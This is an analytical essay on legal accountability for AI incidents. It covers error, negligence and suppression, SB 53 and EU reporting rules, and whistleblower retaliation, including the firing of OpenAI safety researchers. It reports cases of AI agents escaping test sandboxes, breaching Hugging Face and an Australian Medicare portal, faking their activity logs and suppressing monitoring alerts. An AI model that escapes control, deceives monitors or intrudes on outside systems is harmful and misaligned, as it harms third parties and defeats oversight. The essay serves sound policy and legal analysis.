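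Hindsight bias is especially strong with computer logs, because investigators can search them for the one line that mattered. Suppose the company's software produced 1,000 alerts in the month before the escape and one of them pointed to it. Investigators will find that alert easily, and it will look like an ignored warning. A fairer test is to give the whole month's alerts to reviewers who don't know what happened and see whether they pick it out. Documents from before the incident are safer evidence. If an engineer had asked for better isolation in March and a manager had refused because of the cost, their messages would show that the company knew about the danger at the time.

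Sidney Dekker, the safety researcher who co-wrote the study of confidential reporting mentioned earlier, has a more basic objection. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that there is no natural line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Somebody has to draw the line, and who draws it matters more than where they draw it. In an AI company, the manager who insisted on the launch date could sit on the panel that judges the engineer.

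Victims may have the opposite worry, that an industry will excuse itself by calling its choices mistakes. Both objections are good reasons to have someone independent judge what happened, starting with the most senior people who knew about the risk. But a regulator still has to decide whom to fine, so it still needs a line between honest error and misconduct.

### Four outcomes

The same escape could lead to any of four findings, depending on the evidence.

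| Finding | What happened | Evidence | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The team checked the environment properly, but the usual method couldn't detect the flaw | Records of the check; peers who would have approved it; a prompt and complete report | Repair, compensation for the victim and shared lessons, with no penalty |
| Negligence | The manager skipped a required check, or nobody read the alerts | Unanswered warnings; an unused procedure; peers who would have caught the flaw | Compulsory repairs and a fine, smaller if the company reported promptly and larger if it knowingly took the risk |
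| Misleading statement | The company announced that staff watched every test, but nobody worked at weekends | A gap between the statement and records that the speaker had or could easily have checked | A public correction and a penalty that rises with what the speaker knew |
| Suppression | An executive had the logs deleted or threatened the engineer | Deletion after the discovery; orders to write nothing down; different stories for different audiences | The largest fines, no leniency for the company, and prosecution of individuals who broke the law |

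An authority may reach several of these findings about the same company. Even if the escape in May was an honest error, deleting the log in June is suppression. The authority should judge each act separately, so that the cover-up neither makes the original mistake a crime nor is excused because that mistake was innocent. It also has to penalize a late confession less than continued silence, for the reasons given earlier.

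Suppression means deliberately keeping information from people entitled to it, so silence alone doesn't prove it. A company may say nothing publicly for a week because criminals could use an unrepaired flaw. Such a reason is more credible if someone wrote it down at the time, if it applied to the person left uninformed, and if the silence ended when the reason did. For example, an unrepaired flaw is a good reason not to tell newspapers but a very poor reason not to tell the victim.

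Uber's handling of a 2016 data breach shows how false documents can be evidence of suppression. Hackers took data on about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the Commission and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The false agreements were much stronger evidence of intent than the break-in, which alone might have shown nothing worse than weak security.

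### What companies must report

The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines in SB 53 apply only to *critical safety incidents* and start when the company discovers the incident. An urgent report can go to another appropriate authority, such as the police.

The Act's four kinds of critical safety incident are nearly the same as the four that determine which employees can use its whistleblower protections. However, the text in AGORA shows that the two lists treat stolen model weights differently. A theft that damages property counts when the Act defines whose job qualifies for protection, but the theft has to cause death or bodily injury to trigger the company's duty to report. If spies copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model and hadn't yet used them, this part of the definition would not require a report.

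According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the draft law by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to the current $1 million per violation. The harm requirement excludes many near misses, which are the events that aviation authorities learn most from.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere executive who repeats a claim without checking it could still break the law. The section on penalties mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied would violate the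 Act without facing its fines.

The Act doesn't distinguish negligence from suppression. A company that misses the deadline through confusion and one that hides the incident have both failed to report, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty depends on the "severity of the violation", so a judge could penalize the two companies differently within that limit.

The European rules are broader. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for an initial report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious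 harm. The Commission can also impose the fines described earlier on a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. It can fine a provider for negligence, without proving that anyone meant to deceive it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 was the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors could make it harder for a company to avoid reporting problems by not looking for them.

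### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break SB 53?

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

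OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report.

One disagreement is about what the framework means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The other is about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

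A finding of suppression is unlikely, because OpenAI published its interpretation with the model. The accusation could still be correct, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI would have broken the law even if it sincerely believed it had complied, and its sincerity would mainly affect the size of the fine. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework before the release, since SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

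No public ruling has settled the matter. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project made another accusation in September, saying OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. This claim should be easier to check, because it depends less on interpretation and more on whether the company had published what its framework promised by the release date.

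### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 led to the most serious of these disputes. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The agents escaped through an internal service that fetched software packages, then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own account, as summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The May entry comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and the 7 July entry comes from CyberScoop.

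| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach; OpenAI asks whether it has been affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the attack on its internal package service and starts to revoke stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that its own agents were responsible |
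| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside organisations publish their analysis |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the start of the attack. The count fairly reflects how long Hugging Face waited, but it is a poor measure of concealment because, by OpenAI's timeline, the company announced its role one day after working it out. OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 16 July also suggests that it did not yet know its agents were the attackers, since a company that knew would have had little to gain by drawing attention to itself. Hugging Face took part in both conversations and could contradict OpenAI's timeline.

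Negligence is a more serious possibility. Some people already knew the dangers of such a test. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED for *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that models hacking their way through a company's infrastructure had been a focus of the job there. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped from a sealed test system after a researcher challenged it to try. A competent developer would therefore have taken the possibility of an escape seriously by July.

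According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI may have had a reason not to use them, since blocking hacking would ruin a test of hacking. But it could perhaps have let them raise an alarm without blocking anything.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Understanding a sign and carrying on is reckless, but missing one may be careless or merely unlucky. The evidence from May to 7 July will probably show which happened, but the public has seen little of it.

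The outside analysis can't fill the gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the two organisations agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had investigated. It gives the period studied as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May. OpenAI didn't hide these limits, so they are not suppression, but the analysis doesn't clear the company of negligence.

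#### Was there a duty to report it?

A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It killed and injured nobody, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The official's conclusion is less obvious for the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Mission Local says the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The Act excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to produce it, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, though KQED reads the exclusion as covering evaluations like OpenAI's. A regulator would also have to find that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and no court has considered the point.

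OpenAI itself now wants a stricter rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's computers would have covered this attack regardless of the number of victims.

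#### What OpenAI said, and what it handed over

The state's complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading people, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It says the company assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI said this and its staff knew that nobody was watching for long periods, the statement was misleading whether or not the escape was foreseeable. OpenAI rejects the state's portrayal. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

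The last part of Pusateri's answer is of limited help, as the tugboat owners found. But OpenAI deserves some credit for correcting itself openly. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, and argues that dated corrections like this preserve a record of what people knew and when.

The allegation closest to suppression concerns OpenAI's response to the state's investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. A thin reply doesn't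 by itself prove wrongdoing, because companies may lawfully dispute how much a subpoena covers, and a judge can order them to produce more. It would be suppression if OpenAI knowingly withheld documents it had to hand over. The company says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to. Its dismissal of researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry raises a separate question about retaliation.

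The lawsuit may discourage other developers from disclosing problems voluntarily, because it cites as evidence OpenAI's own report, in October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A court could reduce this effect by treating such reports as a reason for a lower penalty, even when they help to prove the case.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In a separate test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It broke into the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

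OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI can't be blamed for all of that delay. Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in, and was slow to pass the warning on. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the incident during the first 54 days, though an investigator would want to know why its monitoring missed it. The 29 days after 12 August are harder to defend. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister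 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It needed some time to confirm the finding, but it could have told the agency within a few days that an agent had probably got in, and sent the details later.

The choice of inbox was also poor. It is normally used by strangers who notice a weakness in a government website, and a company whose own agent has broken in can telephone a senior official instead. Still, the email disclosed the essential fact that an OpenAI model had found a way to run instructions on the server and read internal files. It also said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, a careful claim that nothing made public so far contradicts.

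The public evidence therefore suggests a slow and badly directed notification more than suppression. The 29 days would look much worse if internal OpenAI messages showed that someone proposed calling the government in August and an executive told them to wait until after a product launch. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law with a deadline for such a report, and SB 53 wouldn't have required a report because nobody was hurt. An Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone broke other laws, including the country's ban on computer intrusion.

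### Anthropic, and incidents that journalists find first

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the tests were misconfigured and the incidents dated back to April.

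This could be a three-month delay or almost no delay. If Anthropic found the breaches in July because OpenAI's trouble had prompted it to search its records, it acted quickly. If its staff understood the breaches in April, it left three victims uninformed until a competitor's scandal made disclosure less embarrassing. An investigator could tell which happened from the dates on the internal reports and on the first messages to the victims. The misconfiguration needs a separate substitution test, because making the same mistake in three tests would be harder to excuse than making it once.

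Some incidents become public only through the press. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. The report shows that OpenAI hadn't told the public, but not whether it knew about the incident, had told the website's owner, or was legally required to disclose it. If OpenAI did know in May, the case for negligence in July is stronger, because it ran further tests after seeing what its agents could do.

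An investigator also shouldn't assume that a company that has reported nothing has had no incidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped, and KQED pointed out that silence from the others didn't mean they had had no such incidents. Meta has since reported some. A regulator that punished only the companies in the news would mostly punish those that had looked for problems and admitted them.

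### When an insider's report is false

The same questions apply to an employee who makes a false accusation. Suppose the engineer tells a regulator that the escaped agent reached a hospital, but the address belonged to a simulated hospital inside the test. If the address looked real and she had no easy way to check it, a competent colleague might have drawn the same conclusion, and the reasonable-belief standard protects her. Punishing her would teach her colleagues to wait until they are certain, which is usually too late in an emergency.

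If she knew that the hospital was simulated and said it was real to delay a rival team's launch, she lied and deserves no protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to have effective penalties for people who knowingly report or publish false information, and to provide compensation for anyone harmed by it. Germany's law allows a fine of up to €20,000 for knowingly publishing false information. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, including a company executive, can go to prison for up to five years.

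Carelessness falls between honest error and lying. Perhaps a colleague had told her that the address was simulated and she didn't bother to check. She may no longer have reasonable grounds for her belief, so she could lose her protection without facing a penalty for lying. German law goes further and makes people pay for damage caused by grossly negligent false reports as well as deliberate ones. This rule is risky in AI, where an employer could call almost any disputed technical judgement grossly negligent and threaten to sue for the cost of a delayed launch.

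Proving that the engineer lied requires evidence of what she believed, such as a message in which she admits that the hospital isn't real, or a log that she altered before sending it. Showing that the report was false isn't enough. Her motives matter much less. Under the Directive, an employee who hates her manager keeps her protection if she had reasonable grounds for what she reported. Someone other than the employer should decide whether she lied, because an employer has an interest in finding that its critics are liars.

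A report can also mix truth and lies. If the engineer invents the hospital but is right that the test environment is open to the internet, the regulator can penalise her for the invention and must still get the connection closed.

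## Deciding whether a dismissal was retaliation

Suppose the company fires the engineer who found the open internet connection, three weeks after she warned her manager and a government authority about it. The company says she broke its security rules by copying test logs to her own laptop. She admits copying them, but says that her colleagues do it all the time and that the company really fired her over the warning. The company could have fired her for both reasons.

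### What each side has to prove

Under most American whistleblower laws, the employee goes first. She has to show that four things are more likely than not:

1. she made a protected disclosure;
2. the employer knew about it or suspected it;
3. she suffered a harm, such as dismissal or the loss of shares;
4. the disclosure helped to cause the harm.

The employer can still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing had she never reported anything.

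The engineer can easily prove that her manager knew about the warning, because she told him. If she had used an anonymous hotline, she would have to show that the company had worked out who she was. She could have trouble if the executive who signed her dismissal had never heard of the warning, though courts often accept a claim when a manager who did know steered the decision.

Employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining, so employees usually have to prove the causal link indirectly. If a company fires an employee three weeks after she complains and says it was for copying logs, the timing suggests retaliation, but much less so if the security team had started checking laptops before she complained. Her case is stronger if the company keeps changing its explanation, skipped its own disciplinary procedure, or let off colleagues who had copied the same logs.

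### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

Some laws use a *but-for* test, under which the employee must prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't reported. The Supreme Court applied this test to people who complain of discrimination at work in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). Under the *contributing factor* test, she only has to show that the report played some part in the decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, a standard between "more likely than not" and the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, SB 53 and California's section 1102.5 all work this way, as would S. 1792, the Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

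Under either test, the court has to decide what would have happened without the report. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the company would have fired the engineer over the laptop alone. She loses under the but-for test, because she would probably have lost her job anyway, but wins under the contributing factor test, because 60% isn't clear and convincing. The law doesn't define that phrase numerically, but judges asked for a number have tended to say about 75%. The choice of test therefore matters most when the chance is between about 50% and 75%, which could easily happen if someone has both raised an alarm and broken a rule.

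In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the employee does not also have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray analysed mortgage-backed bonds for UBS, a Swiss bank, and had to certify that his reports gave his own independent views. He told his manager that two leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to slant them. The manager then recommended removing him, and UBS fired him in February 2012, citing financial difficulties. A jury found for Murray and recommended nearly $1 million, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury to require proof of retaliatory intent.

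The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee has to prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer felt hostility. A manager who likes the engineer and fires her only because her warnings upset the launch team has still retaliated. The ruling covers only Sarbanes-Oxley, but courts would probably read S. 1792 the same way because it uses the same rules of proof.

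In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict in Murray's case again, because the judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him. It held that the report must actually have contributed to that decision. Murray faced the prospect of a new trial thirteen years after his dismissal.

California's highest court made a similar point about mixed motives in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). A paint salesman had reported a plan to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that a retailer couldn't return it, and his employer later fired him, citing poor performance. The court said he didn't have to prove that this explanation was false. An employer with a genuine complaint about an employee can still be liable if it would have tolerated the same problem in someone who kept quiet.

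The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires employees to prove less. If the engineer worked in Paris and showed that she had made a protected report and then lost her job, the court would presume retaliation. The company would have to prove that it had justified grounds for dismissing her.

### What a successful employee receives

Under S. 1792, an employee who wins her case would get her old job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for her other losses, including legal costs. Sarbanes-Oxley offers much the same but doesn't double the pay. In California, an employer that breaks section 1102.5 can also owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000. SB 53 adds legal fees for employees who win and lets a court order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

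The value of double back pay depends on what counts as pay. In the earlier example of an employee deciding whether to report, the engineer stood to lose $200,000 in pay, $800,000 in shares and $500,000 in later earnings. Doubling only the pay gives her $400,000, about a quarter of her $1.5 million loss, and she has to prove the rest separately. If the court treats the shares as pay too, she receives $2 million, which is more than she lost.

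These sums are tiny for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $2 million in less than an hour, and $10,000 in about 16 seconds. Such a company may care more about having to hand over its messages and have its executives questioned under oath, though a private arbitration would keep most of that from the public.

Reinstatement could matter more to the company than compensation because it brings back the employee the company wanted to remove. But an AI company can argue that it no longer trusts her with its secrets, and a judge may award future pay instead of ordering the company to take her back. She would then have compensation but no access to the models she had warned about.

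Few employees have won retaliation complaints outright. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied the first three years of whistleblower decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided, and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing. Moberly found that decision-makers often read the law narrowly, and sometimes wrongly, so many employees lost before anyone seriously examined why the company had fired them. In later years, the Labor Department has still formally upheld only a small percentage of whistleblower complaints, while many more have settled.

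These rates suggest that a favourable burden of proof is of little use to an employee who can't get past the first step. They don't show how many of the employees suffered retaliation, because some complaints are weak and companies have reason to settle the strongest ones. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, so it has no useful success rate yet.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the most prominent AI case, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a program manager on the safety team, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The fullest account of what led up to the firings is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

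All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, and researchers read it to check whether a model is misbehaving. During the summer, AI researchers were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies to avoid these designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included the company's chief scientist.

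By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt the proposal with the company's secrets removed.

Korbak was meanwhile working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal.

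On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They questioned the three and some other employees, examined phones, and found that some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

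#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with their dismissals. In a statement that The Indian Express reproduces, the company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company hasn't said publicly what information was involved.

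OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face break-in.

#### What the researchers say

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak says the company told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni says it told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley.

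Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had needed access to it for recruiting, and says she asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and, she says, told nobody what was in it. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. The company's explanation may have changed, or it may object to something Wang did after reading the email.

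On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs and with the knowledge of board members and top executives. Scripps News quotes their claim that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside colleagues, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

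OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

#### What happened next

METR, which might know what Korbak told its staff, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. METR and Redwood later told the Journal that they take confidentiality seriously. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denied giving confidential information to The Information. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR hasn't come true so far. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

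On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. By the start of December, neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers seems to have become public.

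### Whether the law would protect them

If the three worked in California, their best claims would probably be under SB 53 or section 1102.5. They clearly suffered a harm, and OpenAI knew they had concerns, since its statement praises their willingness to speak up. That praise wouldn't help the company much under the reasoning in *Murray*, because a company can fire people for what they said even if it admires them for speaking up.

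The difficulty is finding a protected disclosure. METR is not a protected recipient under SB 53, because it is a nonprofit, not the Attorney General or a federal authority, and its staff were not Korbak's managers or fellow employees. A lawyer could argue that METR was acting for OpenAI in the company's own investigation, so telling METR was like telling a colleague with power to investigate. But the Act refers to employees, and a court would have to read that word very broadly to include METR's staff. S. 1792 wouldn't help either, because its list of recipients doesn't include independent evaluators.

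If OpenAI fired Korbak purely for how he spoke to METR, which he says is the reason it gave him, the dismissal may have been lawful under SB 53, however useful the conversations were. To win, he would have to show that something else contributed to the dismissal. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Such a warning could be protected if he made it to someone with authority over him.

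It would depend on what he said. A report that a particular model hides so much of its reasoning that the company's monitors would miss an escape might describe a specific and substantial danger. A proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs sounds more like policy advice. Balesni's proposal, as the press describes it, is closer to advice, though he may have said more in private. Either man would be in a better position if he had reported that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework.

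Wang would have the hardest time with this step. She helped organise the call for slower AI development and had signed an open letter about it, but SB 53 doesn't protect appeals to the public. It is also less clear whether her job as a program manager makes her a covered employee. A court would judge the three claims separately, so one could succeed while the others failed.

### Breach or pretext

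Suppose one of them did make a protected disclosure. The court would then have to decide whether it contributed to the dismissal and whether OpenAI would have fired the person anyway. These are the questions whose answers would help most:

| Question | Answer that would favour OpenAI | Answer that would favour the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What did they share? | Design secrets that nobody had cleared for release | Documents with the secrets taken out, or nothing confidential |
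| What had OpenAI allowed? | Contact on agreed subjects, using company systems only | Contact with Greenblatt, with no clear rule about Signal |
| What happened to others? | It fired people for similar breaches even if they had never raised concerns | Other staff used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs |
| When did suspicion begin? | After evidence about the leak pointed to them | After they had argued with managers, and before any evidence of a leak |
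| What did the decision-makers write? | A discussion of the breach | Complaints about the researchers' safety work |

The third question is especially important because the Journal says that OpenAI questioned other employees too. If some of them had also used disappearing messages and OpenAI didn't punish them, it would have to explain the difference in treatment. It might be able to, since deleting a lunch invitation is less serious than deleting a discussion of Astra's design.

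OpenAI can't easily prove what the disappearing messages contained, and the researchers can't easily show that the messages were harmless. The messages would look worse if OpenAI had already told staff to preserve everything about the Hugging Face break-in for investigators, but no one has said publicly whether it had.

Some of the public evidence favours the researchers. They say they got no written reasons, the company's objection to Wang's conduct remains unclear, and managers had argued with Korbak over METR's access. But the leak investigation is a plausible explanation for why OpenAI acted when it did. Korbak had also posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company had tolerated open criticism. The public evidence isn't enough to tell a real breach from a pretext. Both sides may also be honest. Balesni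 said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### Two earlier cases

OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in spring 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* gives the reported reason as "allegedly leaking information". He later said he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety planning after removing anything sensitive. Before that, he had written a memo criticising the company's protection against foreign spies and shared it with board members, and HR had given him a formal warning. thezvi relays his account that OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that taking his concerns to the board had led to his dismissal.

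If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he could pass even the but-for test, because he would have kept his job without the memo. S. 1792 might well cover such a memo, since it protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. In 2024, he would have needed to connect the memo to a breach of an existing law.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". A court would want to know whether the colleague had complained before or after she objected to the plan. Even if she proved the accusation was a pretext, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, because erotica is not a catastrophic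 risk. She would need grounds to believe the plan broke a law, such as one protecting children.

The cases look alike because each person had challenged OpenAI before it accused them of misconduct. But the press is more interested in a dismissal when the person is known for warning about AI. Nobody can tell whether outspoken employees are more likely to be fired without knowing how many others OpenAI kept and how many quiet employees it fired for similar conduct.

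### Why silence about the reasons spreads

An unexplained dismissal can frighten colleagues even if the company had an excellent reason for it. Suppose an employee who has found a danger thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI fired the three for speaking up. She puts her own risk of being fired for reporting at 40% if it did and 2% if it didn't, which averages to 21%. With $1.5 million to lose, as in the earlier example, she expects to lose $315,000 by reporting. The engineer valued a one-in-ten chance of preventing the accident at $200,000, so an employee with the same priorities would keep quiet.

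Now suppose the company gives a convincing explanation and the employee becomes 90% sure that the dismissals were justified. Her estimated risk drops to 5.8% and her expected loss to $87,000, so she reports. The facts of the dismissals are the same in both cases. (The percentages are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on their exact size.)

Staff may also stop doing things the company never meant to forbid. If they can't tell whether Korbak's offence was using Signal, talking to Greenblatt or revealing a secret, their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Korbak and Wang both have an interest in making these claims, but such fear would be reasonable.

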